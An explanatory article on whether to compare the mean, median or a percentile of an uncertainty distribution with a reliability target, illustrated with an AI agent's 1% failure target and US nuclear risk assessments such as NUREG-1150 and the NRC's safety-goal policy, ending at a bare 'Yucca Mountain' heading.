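# Choosing the mean, the median or a percentile to test a reliability target against uncertain measurements

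## What does it mean to test a reliability target against an uncertain measurement?

A reliability target is a maximum failure rate or a minimum success rate that a system must meet. Nuclear regulators set targets for reactor accidents, and developers can set them for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Testers cannot observe the true failure rate, so they estimate it from a limited number of trials. This leaves a range of plausible values, some of which may be below the target and others above it. The uncertainty distribution describes how credible each value is.

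Suppose an agent must fail in at most 1% of its runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. Testers give it 100 runs and see no failures. If they started with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 100% as equally credible, their uncertainty distribution for the failure probability now has a median of 0.7%, a mean of 0.98% and a 95th percentile of 2.9%. The agent passes if they compare the median or the mean with the target, but fails if they compare the 95th percentile.

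### The parts of the test

The target is 1%, and the quantity it limits is the failure probability, the chance that a single run fails. The success probability is one minus the failure probability, so "at most 1% failures" and "at least 99% successes" are the same target. The evidence is everything the testers know that bears on the failure probability, which here means 100 runs without a failure plus anything relevant they knew beforehand. The summary statistic is the one number they take from the uncertainty distribution and compare with the target to reach a verdict of pass or fail. Two people can agree on the target, the quantity and the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts because they chose different summary statistics.

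An agent's failure probability is defined only for a particular population of tasks and a particular way of running the agent. Testers who draw 100 easy tasks can estimate only how often the agent fails on easy tasks, whether they use the mean, the median or a percentile.

### Chance variation and uncertainty about the rate

An agent with a failure probability of exactly 1% gets through 100 runs without failing about 37% of the time, fails once about 37% of the time, fails twice about 18% of the time, and fails three or more times in the remaining 8%. This is chance variation, and it would remain even if the testers knew the true failure probability. Uncertainty about the underlying rate comes from the testers' limited knowledge, and more runs reduce it.

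Risk analysts call the first kind aleatory and the second epistemic. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain the distinction in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a model that calculates the frequency of accidents from the probabilities of component failures and other events.) They say that learning more about a system does not reduce aleatory uncertainty, whereas epistemic uncertainty is the lack of knowledge about the system or the model.

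Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give a well-known statement of the idea of a probability distribution over a rate in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They attribute much of the long quarrel about the meaning of probability to the use of one word for two things. They reserve "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a degree of belief. They define the scale of belief using a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence that someone about to draw a coupon blindfolded has of getting number 632 or lower.

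Once the words are separate, it makes sense to speak of the probability of a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with a coin. The chance of heads on the next toss is a single number, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses calls for a curve that shows how credible each possible share is. They also imagine running the same power plant for millions of years. Its turbine would trip at a definite rate over that time, but nobody knows the rate, so the curve describes what an analyst believes about it. For the agent, the corresponding number is the share of runs that would fail if the testers could keep repeating the evaluation forever.

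The single-number answer follows from the curve. If p is a possible failure probability and f(p) is the weight that the uncertainty distribution gives it, then

P(the next run fails) = ∫ p · f(p) dp

and the right-hand side is the mean of the distribution. One cannot go the other way and recover the curve from the mean, which is why Kaplan and Garrick regard the curve as the fuller description.

Even a 95th percentile accounts only for the uncertainties that someone has put into the distribution. Drouin and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about parameters (such as a pump's failure rate), models (such as how a seal behaves when cooling stops) and completeness (which causes of accidents are missing from the analysis). Analysts routinely put probability distributions on parameters. They usually handle the choice of model by checking whether other assumptions change the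 answer, and they deal with known omissions by extending the analysis or bounding what the omissions could add. For causes that nobody has thought of, they rely on safety margins and similar protections.

### Mean, median and percentile

The mean is the average of the plausible failure probabilities, each weighted by its credibility. By the formula above, it is also the probability that the next run fails, so it is the natural figure for someone betting on that run. A small chance of a very high failure probability can raise the mean substantially, and in a skewed distribution such as the lognormal, the mean can be far above the median.

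The true figure is as likely to be above the median as below it. The analyst judges that there is a 95% chance that the true figure is no higher than the 95th percentile. Kaplan and Garrick similarly interpret the 90th percentile of their curves as 90% confidence that the frequency is no larger than that value.

The median and 95th percentile tests can give different verdicts because they require different probabilities that the agent meets the target. Requiring the median to be no higher than the target is the same as requiring at least a 50% probability that the agent meets it. Requiring this of the 95th percentile raises the minimum to 95%. After 100 clean runs, and with the uniform prior, there is about a 64% probability that the agent's failure probability is 1% or less, so it passes the median test for a 1% target but falls well short on the 95th percentile test. The mean test can't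 be restated this way, because the mean depends on how far above the target the failure probability might be, as well as on how likely it is to be above it.

Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to all three tests. They argue that a single number is not enough to convey a risk, and that reducing a family of curves to one figure loses a great deal of information. They also doubt that anyone can call a risk acceptable without considering its costs, its benefits and the alternatives. Taken in full, this is an objection to any reliability target. But a regulator or a developer often has to decide yes or no, and any rule for doing so discards information. The warning seems better taken as a reason to choose the statistic openly and to publish the distribution with the result.

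### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

Testers report uncertainty in two forms that look alike. One is the Bayesian credible interval, a range taken from the uncertainty distribution. To get that distribution, the tester starts with a prior, which records how credible each failure probability seemed before the test, and reweights each value by how probable the test results would be if that value were true. An agent with a failure probability of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, while an agent at 3% has a chance of just under 5%. A clean test therefore makes 0.1% about 19 times more credible relative to 3% than it was before. A 90% credible interval contains the true figure with 90% probability, given the prior and the data. For the agent, it runs from 0.05% to 2.9%, with 5% of the probability on either side.

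A confidence interval instead treats the failure probability as a fixed, unknown number with no distribution. The percentage describes the method used to compute the interval. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, the method gives a bound below the true failure probability in at most 5% of repeated tests. After 100 runs without a failure, the bound is about 3.0%, because an agent with that failure probability has only about a 5% chance of completing all 100 runs without failing.

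The credible figure of 2.9% and the confidence figure of 3.0% are close because the prior was uniform. A different prior would change the credible figure but not the confidence bound. Confidence methods also limit the choice of statistic, because they give no distribution of the failure probability and so no mean or median to compare with the target. They give only a bound and the raw failure rate, which is zero after 100 clean runs and would pass any target.

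An NRC example about losing the outside power supply shows how much the prior can matter. A piece of equipment failed to start once in 75 demands, a raw rate of 1.3%. The prior, which comes from industry experience, has a mean of 0.5%. Combining them gives a mean of 0.74% and a 90% interval from 0.13% to 1.8%. Against an illustrative target of 1%, the equipment would pass on its mean and fail on the upper end of its interval, just as the agent does. It would fail on the raw rate alone. The same example records no failures in 146 hours of running, which lowers the mean failure rate only from 0.0012 to 0.0010 per hour. The small drop is reasonable because the prior mean already implied fewer than 0.2 failures over that time.

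The uniform prior is far from this. Its mean is 50%, so a tester who adopts it starts out expecting the agent to fail half its runs. A tester with records of similar agents would start from a different prior. Kaplan and Garrick build general engineering knowledge and experience with similar plants into the prior, then add the plant's own record as evidence. They hold that two rational people with identical information must arrive at the same probability curve. In practice people rarely share all their information, so a tester who reports a credible interval should state the prior with it.

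### Why the bound should be one-sided

A target of at most 1% failures sets only an upper limit on the failure probability, so the lower end of an interval doesn't affect whether the agent passes. A two-sided interval also lets a developer make a weak argument. The agent's 90% interval, from 0.05% to 2.9%, contains 1%, so the developer could truthfully report that the results are "consistent with" meeting the target, even though they are equally consistent with a failure probability of 2.5%.

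A rule that specifies only "95% confidence" could refer to either of two percentiles. A two-sided 95% interval usually leaves 2.5% of the probability at each end, so its upper limit is the 97.5th percentile. The 95th percentile is the upper limit of a two-sided 90% interval. For the agent, the 97.5th percentile is 3.6% and the 95th is 2.9%. An agent with a somewhat longer test record might pass under one reading of the rule and fail under the other.

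### The two wrong verdicts

A tester can pass a system whose true failure probability is above the target, or fail one whose true failure probability is at or below it.

In a 100-run test with the uniform prior, requiring either the median or the mean to be at most 1% means that an agent passes only if it never fails a run, because a single failure raises the mean to 2.0% and the median to about 1.6%. Under this rule, an agent with a true failure probability of 2%, twice the target, still passes about 13% of the time, while an agent at 0.5% fails the test about 39% of the time. If the testers use the 95th percentile instead, no agent can pass, because even with no failures in 100 runs the 95th percentile is 2.9%.

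For a test of fixed length, a stricter statistic lowers the chance of passing a system that misses the target but raises the chance of failing one that meets it. Reducing both risks at once takes more evidence. The choice of statistic should depend on how serious each mistake would be, which the tester can't learn from the test data.

### The cautious side depends on the claim

So far, being cautious has meant using the lower end of the plausible success probabilities, or equivalently the upper end of the plausible failure probabilities. This is right when a developer claims that a system is reliable. But when the claim is that a system lacks some dangerous ability, success is the bad outcome, so being cautious means using the upper end of the plausible success probabilities.

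Suppose a model succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at a task, and the line that matters is a success probability of 90%. With a uniform prior, the 5th percentile of the success probability is about 84% and the 95th is about 94%. If the task is processing invoices, the developer wants to claim at least 90%, and needs a high lower bound. The bound is 84%, so the claim does not stand. If the task is breaking into a computer network, the developer wants to claim that the model is below 90%, which evaluators call ruling out the ability: showing, with a stated confidence, that a system lies below a threshold. That takes a low upper bound. The bound is 94%, so this claim does not stand either. (A real threshold for a dangerous ability might well be far lower. Using 90% for both only keeps the comparison simple.)

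The mean and the median are both a little over 89%, so a tester who uses either one concludes, for both claims, that the model falls short of 90%. The tester is then right not to claim that the model is reliable enough for the invoices, since the evidence doesn't support that, but also clears it for the network when its reliability may well be above 90%.

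## How can the same uncertainty pass on its median and fail on its mean?

After 100 clean runs, the uncertainty distribution for the agent's failure probability had a median of 0.7% and a mean of 0.98%. A median test and a mean test would give different results only if the target fell between those two figures. The gap can be far wider for reactor accidents. Severe accidents are too rare to count, so analysts estimate their frequency with a PRA, and the plausible values often span a factor of ten or more.

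A common benchmark in US reactor regulation is one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, which engineers write as 1e-4 per reactor-year. This equals 100 accidents per million reactor-years, a unit that makes small frequencies easier to compare.

### The lognormal distribution

A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm has a normal distribution, or bell curve. The quantity is then as likely to be above its median by more than a given factor as below it by more than the same factor. An analyst who uses a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 accidents per million reactor-years therefore considers a true value above 300 as likely as one below 3.

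The lognormal suits failure rates because a rate can't be negative, and engineers often know one only "to within a factor of ten". It is also convenient for calculation. A PRA calculates the frequency of an accident by multiplying the frequency of the event that starts it by the probability that each safeguard fails. If all of those are lognormal and independent, the product is lognormal too. Other skewed distributions also work. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, uses a gamma distribution for pump and generator failure rates and the lognormal elsewhere. When the lognormal is used for a probability, it puts some weight on values above 100%, but the error is negligible when failures are rare.

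Two numbers define a lognormal distribution: its median, and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, σ. Analysts usually describe the width by the error factor (EF), which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. In a normal distribution the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so

EF = exp(1.645σ)

The mean is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The exponential factor is always above one, because high values raise an average more than low values reduce it. With a median of 30, the values 300 and 3 are each a factor of ten from the median, but their average is about 150.

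By the same formula, the mean lies σ²/2 above the median on the logarithmic scale, which is σ/2 standard deviations. It falls at percentile Φ(σ/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its centre. This is the 63rd percentile at an error factor of 3, the 76th at 10 and the 85th at 30. For a lognormal of known width, a mean test therefore requires a definite probability of meeting the target, and that probability rises with the width. An analyst needs to be 63% sure that the plant meets the target if the error factor is 3, and 85% sure if it is 30.

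### More uncertainty around the same median

Suppose three analysts study the same plant and all arrive at a median of 30 accidents per million reactor-years. They differ only in how sure they are.

| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Statistics that meet a target of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 37.5 | 90 | Median, mean, 95th percentile |
| 10 | 30 | 80 | 300 | Median, mean |
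| 30 | 30 | 254 | 900 | Median |

The 95th percentile exceeds the target once the error factor is above 3.3, and the mean exceeds it once the error factor is above about 13. The median stays at 30, below the target, whatever the error factor.

The analyst with an error factor of 30 still gives the plant a 72% chance of meeting the target. The accident frequency averages about 24 in the cases where the plant meets the target and about 850 in the cases where it doesn't. Weighting these averages by their probabilities gives the mean of 254, nearly all of which comes from the 28% chance that the plant misses the target.

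### More uncertainty around the same mean

Now suppose the mean stays at 80 while the distribution widens. This could happen if an industry's accident record established the average frequency, but nobody knew how much plants differed or whether a particular plant was one of the safer ones. The median must fall as the upper tail grows, since otherwise the mean would rise.

| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of missing a target of 100 |
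|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 80 | 192 | 25% |
| 15 | 21 | 80 | 309 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 80 | 159 | 7% |
| 224 | 0.36 | 80 | 80 | 4% |
| 300 | 0.20 | 80 | 59 | 4% |

The 95th percentile rises at first and then falls. Combining the two formulas shows why:

95th percentile = mean × exp(1.645σ − σ²/2)

The first term in the exponent grows in proportion to σ and the second in proportion to its square, so the second eventually becomes larger. The 95th percentile peaks at σ = 1.645, an error factor of 15, and more uncertainty then lowers it. It drops below the target of 100 at an error factor of about 177 and below the mean at 224.

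So an analyst who knows very little can pass a test that a better-informed analyst with the same mean would fail. This can happen because a percentile doesn't depend on how high the values above it are. Suppose there is a 96% chance that a plant can never have an accident, and a 4% chance that it has 2,000 accidents per million reactor-years. The mean is 80 and the 95th percentile is zero. If the bad case were 20,000 instead, the mean would be 800 and the 95th percentile would still be zero. In the last row of the table, the 4% of cases that miss the target have an average frequency of about 2,100 and account for about 95% of the mean.

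This is probably a minor concern for a regulator who uses the 95th percentile, because an error factor of 177 would be extraordinary for a whole plant and the effect depends on the mean staying the same. If an analyst becomes less confident but keeps the same median, the 95th percentile rises without limit, so the plant becomes more likely to fail, as the test's users would want. The median has the same weakness at ordinary error factors. A plant with a mean of 200, twice the target, has a median of 160 at an error factor of 3 and fails, but at an error factor of 10 its median is 75 and it passes. It fails on its mean in both cases, because widening the distribution around the same mean can lower the median or the 95th percentile but not the mean.

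### When two parts share one uncertain failure probability

A test on the mean still depends on calculating the mean correctly, and a common shortcut can make it too low. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the US power industry's research institute, describes the shortcut. The analyst replaces each uncertain failure probability with its mean, multiplies the means together for each combination of failures that leads to core damage, and adds up the results. The total, called a point estimate, equals the true mean if the uncertainties about the different parts are unrelated. They are often related, because analysts estimate the failure probabilities of similar parts from the same data.

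Consider two identical pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone. They share one unknown failure probability, p. For any given p the pumps fail independently, so both fail with probability p². The analyst doesn't know p and has to average p² over the uncertainty distribution. The variance of p is the average squared distance from its mean, and multiplying that out gives Var(p) = E[p²] − E[p]², where E stands for the mean. Rearranged, this is

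P(both fail) = E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

The point estimate is E[p]², which leaves out the variance of p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2%. Its mean is 0.1%, so the point estimate is one in a million. But the probability that both pumps fail is equally likely to be 0 or four in a million, so its correct mean is two in a million.

Risk analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It needs no physical link between the pumps. If one fails, that is evidence that p is high, and so the other is more likely to fail than the analyst had thought. (The same algebra applies to successes: an agent's chance of succeeding several times in a row exceeds its mean success probability multiplied by itself, if one uncertain probability governs every run.)

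For a lognormal p, the true figure is exp(σ²) times the point estimate. This ratio is 1.6 at an error factor of 3, 7.1 at 10 and 72 at 30. The error grows with more redundancy: with three pumps instead of two, the ratio at an error factor of 10 rises from 7.1 to 357.

An error that large can change whether a plant meets its target. Suppose p has a mean of one in 1,000 and an error factor of 10, the plant needs the pumps 30 times a year, and core damage follows whenever both pumps fail. The point estimate of 30 accidents per million reactor-years meets the target of 100, but the true mean is 213, which exceeds it.

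Replacing one pump with a different make, whose failure probability is equally uncertain but estimated from separate data, leaves the median accident frequency at about 4.2, so a median test could not distinguish the two designs. The mean falls from 213 for the identical pumps to 30 for the mixed pair, and the 95th percentile falls from about 420 to about 110.

The correction is smaller when the distributions are less extreme. Deng calculates it for two motor-driven pumps and for two emergency diesel generators, each of which has to run for 24 hours. The true probability that both pumps fail is three times the point estimate. With three pumps, the true probability that all of them fail is 15 times the point estimate. For the two generators, whose failure rate is less uncertain relative to its mean, the ratio is about 1.5.

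Deng's figures also show when the correction matters little. Deng puts the probability that two pumps fail together from a common cause, such as the same maintenance mistake, at about nine in a million. This is about 160 times the corrected probability that both fail separately. The common-cause term contains p only once, so there is no square to average and the point estimate is almost exact. The correlation can dominate a PRA only where combinations of separate failures contribute much of the total.

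EPRI reports that the PRA standard of the American engineering societies requires analysts to account for the correlation "when significant", and that its most demanding tier requires a full calculation with distributions. The usual method is simulation. The computer draws a value for each uncertain parameter, uses that value for every part that shares the parameter, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats. Drawing a separate value for each part would lose the correlation and understate both the mean and the spread of the results.

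The simulation also needs many draws, because rare high values contribute so much to the mean. For a lognormal with an error factor of 10, Deng calculates that it takes about 170,000 draws to estimate the mean with a 90% confidence interval no wider than 2% of its value. The same precision for the 95th percentile takes about 237,000. At an error factor of 3 the figures fall to 16,500 and 54,000.

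### Results for five American plants

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, estimated the risks of five US nuclear plants and published all of these statistics for each. Its analysts put probability distributions on the uncertain inputs, many of them drawn from plant records. For the important questions with little data, the NRC convened seven panels of three to ten experts, trained them in estimating probabilities and warned them about overconfidence. Analysts interviewed the experts separately and gave each one's distribution equal weight. They combined the inputs by Latin hypercube sampling, a form of simulation that spreads its draws evenly over each input's range. Since many of the inputs were judgments, the NRC says readers must treat the resulting distributions as subjective too.

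These NRC figures are in core damage accidents per million reactor-years. They count only accidents caused by "internal events", which are mainly equipment failures, operator errors and losses of power, and exclude earthquakes and fires.

| Plant | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Statistics that meet a target of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 | Median, mean |
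| Peach Bottom | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13 | Median, mean, 95th percentile |
| Sequoyah | 12 | 37 | 57 | 180 | Median, mean |
| Grand Gulf | 0.17 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 12 | Median, mean, 95th percentile |
| Zion | 110 | 240 | 340 | 840 | None |

All five verdicts are the same whether the test uses the median or the mean. Using the 95th percentile instead would make Surry and Sequoyah fail. Zion misses the target even at its 5th percentile.

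Engineering changes brought Zion under the target. Most of its risk came from relying on the same cooling-water system for both the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps and the pumps that could have replaced water lost through those seals. Zion's owner, Commonwealth Edison, arranged a backup water supply, and the NRC estimates that the changes made by October 1990 cut the mean to about 60. If the distribution kept its relative width, the 95th percentile would still have been about 150.

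The lognormal formulas work quite well on these plants. Dividing each 95th percentile by the median gives error factors from 3.5 at Zion to 10 at Grand Gulf, and the means calculated from them are within about a fifth of the published means. For Surry, the formula gives a mean of exactly 40.

Grand Gulf also has a published point estimate of 2.1, about half its mean of 4.0. Shared failure data would raise the mean above the point estimate, though the NRC doesn't say how much of the gap comes from this. Both numbers are so far below the target that the choice between them doesn't change the result.

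The comfortable passes at Grand Gulf and Peach Bottom should be treated with some caution. The NRC advises care with any core damage frequency below 10 per million reactor-years, because events the analysts left out could add more than that. In *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage*, the study's commentary chapter, the NRC also warns that testing such a result against a goal is not simply "comparing two numbers", and recommends looking at how much of the distribution lies below the goal. That is better than reporting only the median, but like any percentile test it leaves out the far tail.

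For example, the NRC ran the same model of the Surry plant with two sets of estimates of how often strong earthquake shaking occurs at the site, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from EPRI. The Livermore team allowed for a wide range of views on how shaking weakens with distance, while EPRI's team allowed for very little uncertainty about this and focused on mapping earthquake zones in more detail.

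| Earthquake estimates for Surry | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 15 | 120 | 440 |
| EPRI | 6.1 | 25 | 100 |

With the Livermore estimates, Surry's earthquake risk passes easily on its median but fails on its mean. The error factor is 29, close to the 30 in the last row of the fixed-median example. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, about 82% of it lies below the target, so a reader who followed the NRC's advice might well be reassured. With EPRI's estimates, the median and the mean both pass, and the 95th percentile is right at the target. The Livermore median is 2.5 times EPRI's, and because the Livermore estimates also have a wider spread, their mean is nearly 5 times EPRI's.

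Some individual types of accident are even less certain. In one, valves fail and water at reactor pressure bursts low-pressure pipes outside the containment building. For Surry, the NRC gives this accident a median of 0.049, a mean of 1.6 and a 95th percentile of 5.3, so the 95th percentile is more than 100 times the median. The ratio at Sequoyah is about the same. Experts have therefore produced error factors not far from the hundreds for a single accident, though error factors that large may be implausible for a whole plant.

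A target for the whole plant has to cover equipment failures, fires and earthquakes together. The mean of a total is always the sum of the means of its parts, but this generally isn't true of medians or percentiles. For Surry's internal events, the means of the separate accident types add up to 40, the published mean. Their medians add up to 16, while the median of the total is 23, and their 95th percentiles add up to 157, while the 95th percentile of the total is 130. To get the right median or percentile for a total, an analyst has to run the whole simulation again.

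Adding the means for internal events, fires and earthquakes gives Surry a total of about 171 with the Livermore earthquake estimates and 76 with EPRI's, so whether Surry passes on the mean depends on which estimates the regulator accepts. Peach Bottom, which passed on every statistic when only internal events were counted, has a total mean of about 102 with the Livermore estimates and 28 with EPRI's.

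## Why do nuclear regulators compare the mean with the target, and not the median?

The NRC now compares means with its targets, but the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of American reactors reported medians. The change took from 1975 to 1986 and began with a dispute about how uncertain the first estimates were.

### The study that reported medians

Until the mid-1970s, regulators had no method for calculating how often a reactor would have a severe accident. Instead, they chose certain hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and calculated an upper bound on the harm to the public, according to Hossein Nourbakhsh's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the NRC in August 2025 that gives his own views. Some numerical criteria existed before anyone could properly apply them. In 1973, for example, the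 regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors before the NRC, suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, provided a method for calculating the probabilities and consequences of accidents. Norman Rasmussen's team published median estimates and gave the uncertainty as a factor by which to divide and multiply each median. For the probabilities of accidents that cause early deaths, the factor was 5. AEC staff had commented on the statistics while the study was still a draft. Their *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) includes one section on the lognormal distribution and another on the median.

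If the factor of 5 is an error factor, the mean of the corresponding lognormal distribution is only 1.6 times its median. Anyone who accepted the study's uncertainty estimate could therefore think that the choice between mean and median mattered little.

The reviewers didn't accept it. The NRC chartered an outside group in July 1977 to examine the study (NRC, 1979), and the group delivered its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* in September 1978 (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). Harold Lewis, the group's chair, said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to believe Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk of an accident, but was sure the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

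Those two judgments are easy to reconcile if "risk" refers to the median, which can stay the same while the distribution around it widens, but harder if it refers to the mean. With a median of 50 accidents per million reactor-years, correcting the error factor from 5 to 20 would raise the mean from 81 to about 260. So an analyst who greatly understates the uncertainty also understates the mean, unless their estimate of the median was too high.

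In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the contractor Science Applications, Inc. found that Lewis's group and earlier reviews for EPRI agreed on most issues but differed over how pessimistic the study's results were. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, that at worst the study had understated the risk by a factor of less than 4, and that the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was too narrow by a factor of 13. The factor of 12 deserves some caution, since Lewis's group had seen no reason to say whether the study's estimates were too high or too low. But both Science Applications and Lewis's group thought the range was much too narrow, and a wider range made the choice of statistic important.

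### Means, medians and "best estimates"

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania made the question more pressing. Shortly afterwards the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing expert body that advises the NRC, recommended numerical safety goals, and in October 1980 it proposed a trial set. Each rule on accident frequency or risk had an upper limit, above which the risk was unacceptable, and a lower figure to aim for. According to the NRC history, the committee also tentatively proposed spending up to $1 million on safety improvements for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted, with a little extra weight for early deaths in large accidents.

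The NRC also asked for comments on which statistic to compare with the goals. It reported the answers in 1983, in the first revision of its safety-goal document NUREG-0880. Nine commenters wanted means, three wanted medians and eleven wanted "best estimates".

The most popular answer, "best estimate", was also the least definite. It could mean the median, the result of putting a best guess for every input into the model, or the most likely value. For a lognormal distribution, the most likely value is the peak of the curve, which equals the median divided by exp(σ²). With a median of 30 accidents per million reactor-years and an error factor of 10, the peak is at about 4 and the mean is 80. Two analysts could report these two values as best estimates from the same distribution, and they would differ by a factor of almost 20.

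The median is attractive mainly because it is stable. The mean depends heavily on the upper tail, which is usually the part of the distribution analysts know least about. For the plant with a median of 30, increasing the error factor from 10 to 15 raises the mean from 80 to 116, so the plant fails a target of 100. Severe accidents are so rare that the plant's own record could hardly show which error factor is right, and it seems odd for the verdict to depend on that choice.

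A supporter of the mean can reply that the tail matters because most of the expected accidents come from it. If a small change in the tail changes whether the plant meets the target, then the plant's safety depends on something that nobody knows precisely, and the median would not show this.

A mean test also gives plant owners a reason to do research that reduces uncertainty. An owner who can show that the error factor is 10 and not 15 turns a failure into a pass, whereas the same research wouldn't change the result of a median test. But claiming too narrow a range also lowers the mean, which gives the owner a reason to be overconfident. Lewis's group found that the ranges in WASH-1400 were too narrow. A regulator who tests means therefore has to examine the claimed width as closely as the central estimate.

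### The 1986 policy

In its 1986 final policy statement on safety goals, the NRC adopted mean estimates. It reasoned that means are customary in cost-benefit analysis and are the correct statistic for comparing mortality risks.

The goals are themselves comparisons of mortality risk. For people who live near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A similar goal limits the risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The risk from other accidents is the number of deaths divided by the number of people. This is an average over people whose individual risks may be very different, so the reactor figure should also be an average.

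Suppose a country has ten plants. Nine of them would have 10 accidents per million reactor-years and the tenth would have 710, but nobody knows which one is the tenth. Each plant then has a 90% chance of a frequency of 10 and a 10% chance of a frequency of 710, so its uncertainty distribution has a median of 10 and a mean of 80. If the ten plants each ran for a million years, they would have 800 accidents in total, which is ten times the mean. Ten times the median is 100, which misses seven-eighths of the accidents. A comparison with road deaths or fires would therefore be badly wrong if it used the median for reactors.

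The cost-benefit argument is similar. Suppose an improvement would prevent an accident that would cause 1,000 delayed cancer deaths, at a plant with 30 years left to run. The frequency of this accident has a median of 30 and a mean of 80 per million reactor-years. If the regulator uses the mean, the improvement averts 2.4 deaths on average (80 in a million, times 30 years, times 1,000 deaths), which justifies spending up to $2.4 million at the advisory committee's $1 million per death. If the regulator uses the median, the limit is $0.9 million. A regulator who used medians would therefore reject a $2 million improvement at every such plant, even though the deaths it averted would on average be worth more than it cost.

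Both reasons concern deaths, but core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk Apostolakis (2014) gave as an NRC commissioner, presents the benchmark of 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years as a subsidiary objective, alongside a limit of 10 large early releases of radioactive material per million reactor-years. These objectives stand in for the health goals, which an analyst can test only by also modeling how a release would affect people around the site. If core damage frequency is a substitute for expected deaths, the mean is a natural choice for it too. This argument is weaker than the one for deaths themselves because it assumes that deaths rise roughly in proportion to core damage, and a plant with a strong containment building may have far fewer deaths per accident than one without.

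The NRC's policy also required analysts to study the uncertainties and find out which assumptions affect the result most, because the NRC didn't consider the mean sufficient on its own. This is sensible because two plants can pass with the same mean even if one owner knows far less about the risk than the other.

### How the NRC tests a plant today

Regulators often face the comparison when a plant's owner asks to change the terms of its licence, for example to test a pump less often. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives acceptance guidelines for these requests. They look at both the plant's total core damage frequency and the increase that the change would cause, and the values that the owner compares with them are means. In accidents per million reactor-years, the guidelines are:

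| Increase in mean core damage frequency | Will the NRC normally consider the change? |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Yes, even if the owner hasn't calculated the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Yes, if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | No |

A similar set of guidelines for large early releases uses figures ten times lower.

Drouin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about parameters, models and completeness, and divide the work behind this comparison into seven stages, A to G. In stage A, the owner determines what kind of decision the PRA has to support. In stage B, the owner checks whether the PRA covers enough, in enough detail, to support that decision.

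Stage C deals with what the PRA leaves out. The analyst first asks whether the missing item could matter, then uses simple calculations to see whether its contribution is small enough to ignore. This comes before any comparison of means because an omission can change the result. In NUREG-1150, fires account for about 11 accidents per million reactor-years at the Surry plant. An analyst who left out that many would hardly affect the result for a plant with a total of 40, but could wrongly pass one whose other accidents add up to 95.

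In stage D, the analyst assigns distributions to the parameters and propagates them through the model, including the state-of-knowledge correlation. The results are compared with the guidelines only after that.

In Stage E, the analyst examines the choice of models by listing the assumptions relevant to the request, noting any that already make the result pessimistic, and testing whether a reasonable alternative would change the comparison. Assumptions that affect many events in the PRA, or change the structure of the model, take more work to test than those that affect a single event, such as the failure of one pump.

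At Surry, for example, the total mean was 171 with the Livermore laboratory's earthquake estimates and 76 with EPRI's. If the owner asked for a change that adds 5, it would fall within the guidelines only with EPRI's estimates, which put the total below 100.

A regulator could try to settle this by combining the two sets of estimates into one distribution. The mean of the combination is the weighted average of the two means, so Surry's total would exceed 100 if Livermore's estimates had a weight above about 25%. With equal weights, the total would be about 124. Reporting the two results separately avoids an argument about the weights, but somebody still has to decide how seriously to take each result, probably less openly.

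In stage F, when an uncertainty could change the verdict, the owner can redefine the request, perhaps by asking for a smaller change. It can also refine the PRA and recalculate, which at Surry would mean getting better evidence about earthquakes. Or it can offer compensating measures, or a programme to monitor how the equipment performs after the change. The NRC then reviews the request in stage G, considering each kind of uncertainty and how the results compare with the guidelines.

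A mean below the guideline is therefore an important part of the owner's case but doesn't guarantee approval. Drouin and colleagues trace this approach to a 1995 NRC policy that encouraged wider use of PRA to complement the older rules, which require several independent layers of protection whatever a plant's calculated risk. Much of the NRC's caution comes from these other requirements, which may explain why it can accept a statistic that gives only 63% confidence that a plant meets the target at an error factor of 3, or 76% at an error factor of 10.

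### Yucca Mountain

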